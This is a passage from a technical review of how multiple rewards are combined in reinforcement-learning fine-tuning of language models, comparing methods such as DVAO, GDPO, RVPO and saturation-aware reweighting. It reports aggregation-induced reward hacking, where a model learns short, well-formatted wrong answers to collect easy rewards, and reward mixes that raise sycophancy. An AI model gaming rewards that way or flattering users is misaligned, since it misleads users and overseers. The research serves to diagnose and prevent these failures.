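Three separate tests, each with one addition, would all give 0.86. In the combined run the figure could be 0.56, so the primary reward would account for less than a third of the variance in the total. These numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which each change looked beneficial on its own.

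Together, the additions can also reverse the direction in which a trait changes. Suppose the primary reward has a covariance of −0.2 with sycophancy, and each of the three additions has a covariance of +0.1. With one addition, the total is −0.1 and sycophancy still declines. With all three, the total is +0.1 and sycophancy increases. Removing any one of the three brings the total to zero, so sycophancy stops increasing and the team can see that the addition matters.

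Published ablations use several designs. *RELATE* (2026), on a system that writes advertisements, added rewards one at a time. Each reward's result therefore depends on when it was added, and only the last addition shows what a reward contributes to the full mixture. *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision* (2026) trained a model to draw charts from written requests. It trained on each reward alone, which shows what the model can learn from that reward, and also removed each one from the full mixture, which shows what it adds to the others.

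*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) set each of five rewards to zero in turn while training a 4-billion-parameter model to use software tools. Removing the reward for tool names lowered the score on one benchmark of multi-turn tool calls by 6.0 points. Removing the reward for the tools' arguments raised the score on that benchmark but lowered it on another by 4.2 points, apparently because the model began to call tools more aggressively. With only the first benchmark, the team might have dropped a useful reward.

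Removing one reward at a time cannot show that two rewards substitute for each other. Six rewards have 15 pairs and 64 possible combinations, so it makes sense to remove both rewards only in pairs whose scores correlate strongly.

### Does high variance mean a strong signal?

If a safety reward is swamped, the obvious next step is to reduce the influence of whatever has the highest variance. DVAO, which Jiang and colleagues published in May 2026, rests on the opposite view that high variance marks a strong learning signal. Within a group, however, its weighting only rescales the advantage from the plain sum:

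$$A^{\text{DVAO}}_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}\,A^{\text{GRPO}}_j$$

The fraction on the right is the same for every rollout in the group, so the balance between objectives does not change. It is 1 if all the rewards are perfectly correlated and smaller otherwise. For two rewards with equal weighted spread and correlation $\rho$, it is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$.

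DVAO therefore gives less weight to groups in which objectives conflict. If helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of 0.5 on ordinary prompts and −0.8 on dangerous ones, the fractions are 0.87 and 0.32. The dangerous prompts, where the conflict has to be settled, would lose almost two thirds of their weight relative to the ordinary ones.

Jiang and colleagues compared DVAO with three alternatives on mathematics and tool use. The table gives average accuracy.

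| Training | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Tool use, 3B | Tool use, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 47.8% |
| Plain sum | 39.0% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| Per-reward normalisation | 38.8% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% | 52.7% | 60.1% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 63.0% |

DVAO came first in every column, though not by giving high-variance rewards a larger share within each group than the plain sum does.

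Per-reward normalisation on its own nearly matched the plain sum on mathematics, so GDPO's collapse there is not good evidence against it. GDPO adds a second normalisation over the whole batch, which can magnify a weak signal. Wang and colleagues derive, in their paper on saturated rewards, that with one reward this step multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$ when the reward varies within only $M$ of the $B$ groups. If it varies within 5 of 128 groups, the factor is about 5. Nobody has shown that this caused the collapse, and GDPO did well on tool use with the same step.

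Wang and colleagues also retested DVAO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Over three seeds, DVAO averaged 40.0% on four mathematics benchmarks and GDPO averaged 42.6%. On problems like those in training, they scored about the same, with 45.2% for DVAO and 44.8% for GDPO. DVAO's large lead over GDPO therefore seems to depend on the setup.

A second experiment tested the idea that variance indicates a useful signal. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on correctness and length, and set the length reward to zero for an arbitrary 10% or 30% of responses. This adds variance to the length reward without changing how long any response is. If every response would otherwise have earned the full length reward, setting it to zero for 30% of them raises the reward's standard deviation from 0 to 0.46, the same as that of a correctness reward on a problem the model solves 30%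 of the time.

At 10% corruption, no method lost more than 0.4 points of correctness. At 30%, DVAO lost 10.2 points, about as much as it had gained from training, while GDPO lost 5.9. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that DVAO may give more weight to a reward whose variance is only noise. The direction of these results is consistent with that, though each figure comes from a single run.

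Low variance causes its own trouble when an algorithm divides by it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt:

$$\text{mean squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{reward variance}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2$$

where $K$ is the number of rollouts. If the reward variance falls to a hundredth and the noise stays the same, the limit rises a hundredfold. The same reasoning applies when a team normalises a nearly satisfied safety reward by itself.

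But dividing by a small standard deviation also has advantages. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the variance of the reward on a question estimates how sharply the gradient changes for that question, so the division sets a suitable step size for each one. In its experiments on school and competition mathematics, the division helped most in the middle of training, especially on harder questions. Noisy gradients could hide the benefit early in training, and the benefit stopped growing late in training.

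The shuffled control can show whether a particular reward's variance carries useful information. If shuffling a high-variance helpfulness reward leaves held-out helpfulness unchanged, the model was not learning anything useful from that variance.

### Favouring the weakest objective

Other methods do change the balance within a group, and their results can help to identify what was wrong with the original one. RVPO starts from per-reward normalisation but replaces the average of the normalised rewards with a soft minimum:

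$$A^{\text{RVPO}} = -\frac{1}{c}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-c Z_i}\Big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is a rollout's normalised reward on objective $i$, and $n$ is the number of objectives. When $c$ is close to zero, the result is close to the average of the rewards, and as $c$ grows it approaches the lowest one. A rollout that scores 2 on helpfulness and −1 on safety has the same average, 0.5, as one that scores 0.5 on both. With $c = 2$, the first gets −0.65 and the second still gets 0.5, so high helpfulness no longer makes up for poor safety.

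Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged separately. They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with its own scoring criteria. The table shows averages over five seeds for a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
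| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

At the best checkpoint, RVPO's lead over GDPO is about 2.9 standard errors. GDPO already gives the criteria equal variance, so unequal variance cannot explain the gap. The more likely cause is that high scores on some criteria made up for low scores on others. Consistent with this, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% for communication but only 12.3% for completeness after GDPO training.

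RVPO's lead over a single overall score is much less certain, at about 1.3 standard errors for the best checkpoint. The researchers also chose $c$ using HealthBench results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which may have favoured RVPO. With two rewards, for correct tool calls and correct format, RVPO learned the format faster than GDPO but was no more accurate on a separate benchmark.

A soft minimum can also give extra weight to a criterion that scores low because the judge is unreliable. When Montero and colleagues flipped half the judgements on one criterion at random, RVPO gave it 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and a strict minimum gave it 2.10 times. HealthBench scores did not change detectably in either case.

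### Turning down objectives that are nearly satisfied

Saturation-aware reweighting, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also begins with per-reward normalisation. It then multiplies each objective's weight by a power of the room left on its scale:

$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $s_k$ is the saturation ratio defined earlier and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a correctness reward at 40% of its range gets about six times the weight of a format reward at 95%.

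This can reverse the verdict on a rollout that is good on format and bad on correctness. If the format part of its advantage is $\chi$ times as large as the correctness part, with $\chi$ greater than 1, the sign changes at

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\ln \chi}{\ln\big((1-s_{\text{correct}})/(1-s_{\text{format}})\big)}$$

For $\chi = 2$ and the saturation levels above, this is 0.28. At any higher value, the update makes the rollout less likely.

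On the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the method averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for GDPO. Its responses were longer (856 tokens, compared with 487), and its average length reward was lower (0.923, compared with 0.997). The accuracy gain supports the diagnosis that a nearly satisfied length reward had been limiting correctness even after normalisation. The untrained model scored 47.8% with 2,212 tokens per response, so much of the method's benefit was that it shortened answers without losing accuracy.

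*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how quickly easy rewards can dominate training. In a mathematics run with equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between updates 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from about 1.19 to 1.88, out of a possible 2, as the model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. The paper proposes lowering the weight of saturated rewards.

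### Raising the weight when the covariance is low

Of these methods, Lu and Jiang's covariance-based weights link diagnosis and remedy most closely, because the quantity that predicts an objective's decline also triggers the correction. On the two smaller models, the Lagrangian method ended with slightly higher accuracy, but covariance-based weights gave much better conciseness and clarity. A run that raised the weights on the same schedule without measuring covariance would show whether the measurement helped.

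The formula can raise a weight but never lower it. Its target can also be impossible to reach when violations are rare, because a reward's covariance with an advantage of standard deviation 1 cannot exceed the reward's standard deviation. For the harmlessness reward discussed earlier, which 99% of rollouts earn, the within-group standard deviation averages 0.03. Lu and Jiang's lowest target was 0.08, so the weight would keep growing however well the model behaved.

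The methods would treat this harmlessness reward very differently. For example, a group might contain eight rollouts, one of which breaks the rule. The rewards have equal assigned weights, and the helpfulness reward has a standard deviation of 1 and an average at the midpoint of its scale.

| Method | Influence of harmlessness, if helpfulness counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| Plain sum or DVAO | 0.33 |
| Per-reward normalisation | 1 |
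| Saturation-aware reweighting, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 0.05 |
| Covariance-based weights | 0.33 at first, then growing |

RVPO has no single figure because its weights vary by rollout. Nearly all the weight would go to harmlessness for the rollout that breaks the rule.

Saturation-aware reweighting could let other rewards swamp a safety reward because the model is already safe 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that their method does not guarantee that satisfied objectives stay satisfied. A team using it could exempt safety from the reduction in weight, or measure saturation only on prompts that often provoke violations.

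### Equal influence and intended priority

Giving every reward the same influence makes sense only if all the objectives matter equally. A run by Montero and colleagues suggests that ignoring priorities can hurt performance. GDPO's final HealthBench score rose from 0.026 to 0.213 when they applied the weights for essential and optional criteria after normalisation, so that the weights took effect. RVPO without such weights reached 0.204. Each figure comes from one run of the 7-billion-parameter model, but the size of the change suggests that GDPO's late decline was at least partly due to treating optional criteria as essential.

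Correcting a conflict between gradients can also override the intended priorities. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a method that shifts each update towards the objective that would otherwise improve least. They warn that it can shift too far towards an objective that the user gave little weight, so they cap each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user assigned. If the user weights two objectives at 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would put 0.9 on the second, the cap reduces that to 0.2.

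A cap of this kind would also limit how much the correction could improve safety if the developers had set safety's weight too low. When safety is a requirement rather than one preference among several, a team can set the required level directly and use a Lagrange multiplier to find the weight.

### From small runs to large models

Repeating a full training run for every reward, weight and seed takes too much time and compute for most large models. *ReFIne* (2025), which trained reasoning models with four rewards, tested reward removal only on its smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) because a single run took about two days.

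Results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one. In the mathematics runs by Jiang and colleagues, training on accuracy alone instead of the plain sum of accuracy and length raised accuracy by 0.9 points at 4 billion parameters and by 6.3 points at 8 billion. A team that had tested only the smaller model would have thought the length reward barely reduced accuracy. On tool use, per-reward normalisation scored 2.5 points higher than the plain sum at 3 billion parameters but 14 points lower at 7 billion, where it did worse than no training.

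Small runs are still useful for finding faults in the rewards and choosing which interventions to repeat. The team can then branch the large run from one checkpoint into four short continuations: one unchanged, one without the safety reward, one with its weight tripled and one with its scores shuffled. A hundred updates may be enough to show whether held-out safety scores respond. The team should repeat the test from a later checkpoint, because the covariance between safety and the total reward can change sign as training continues.
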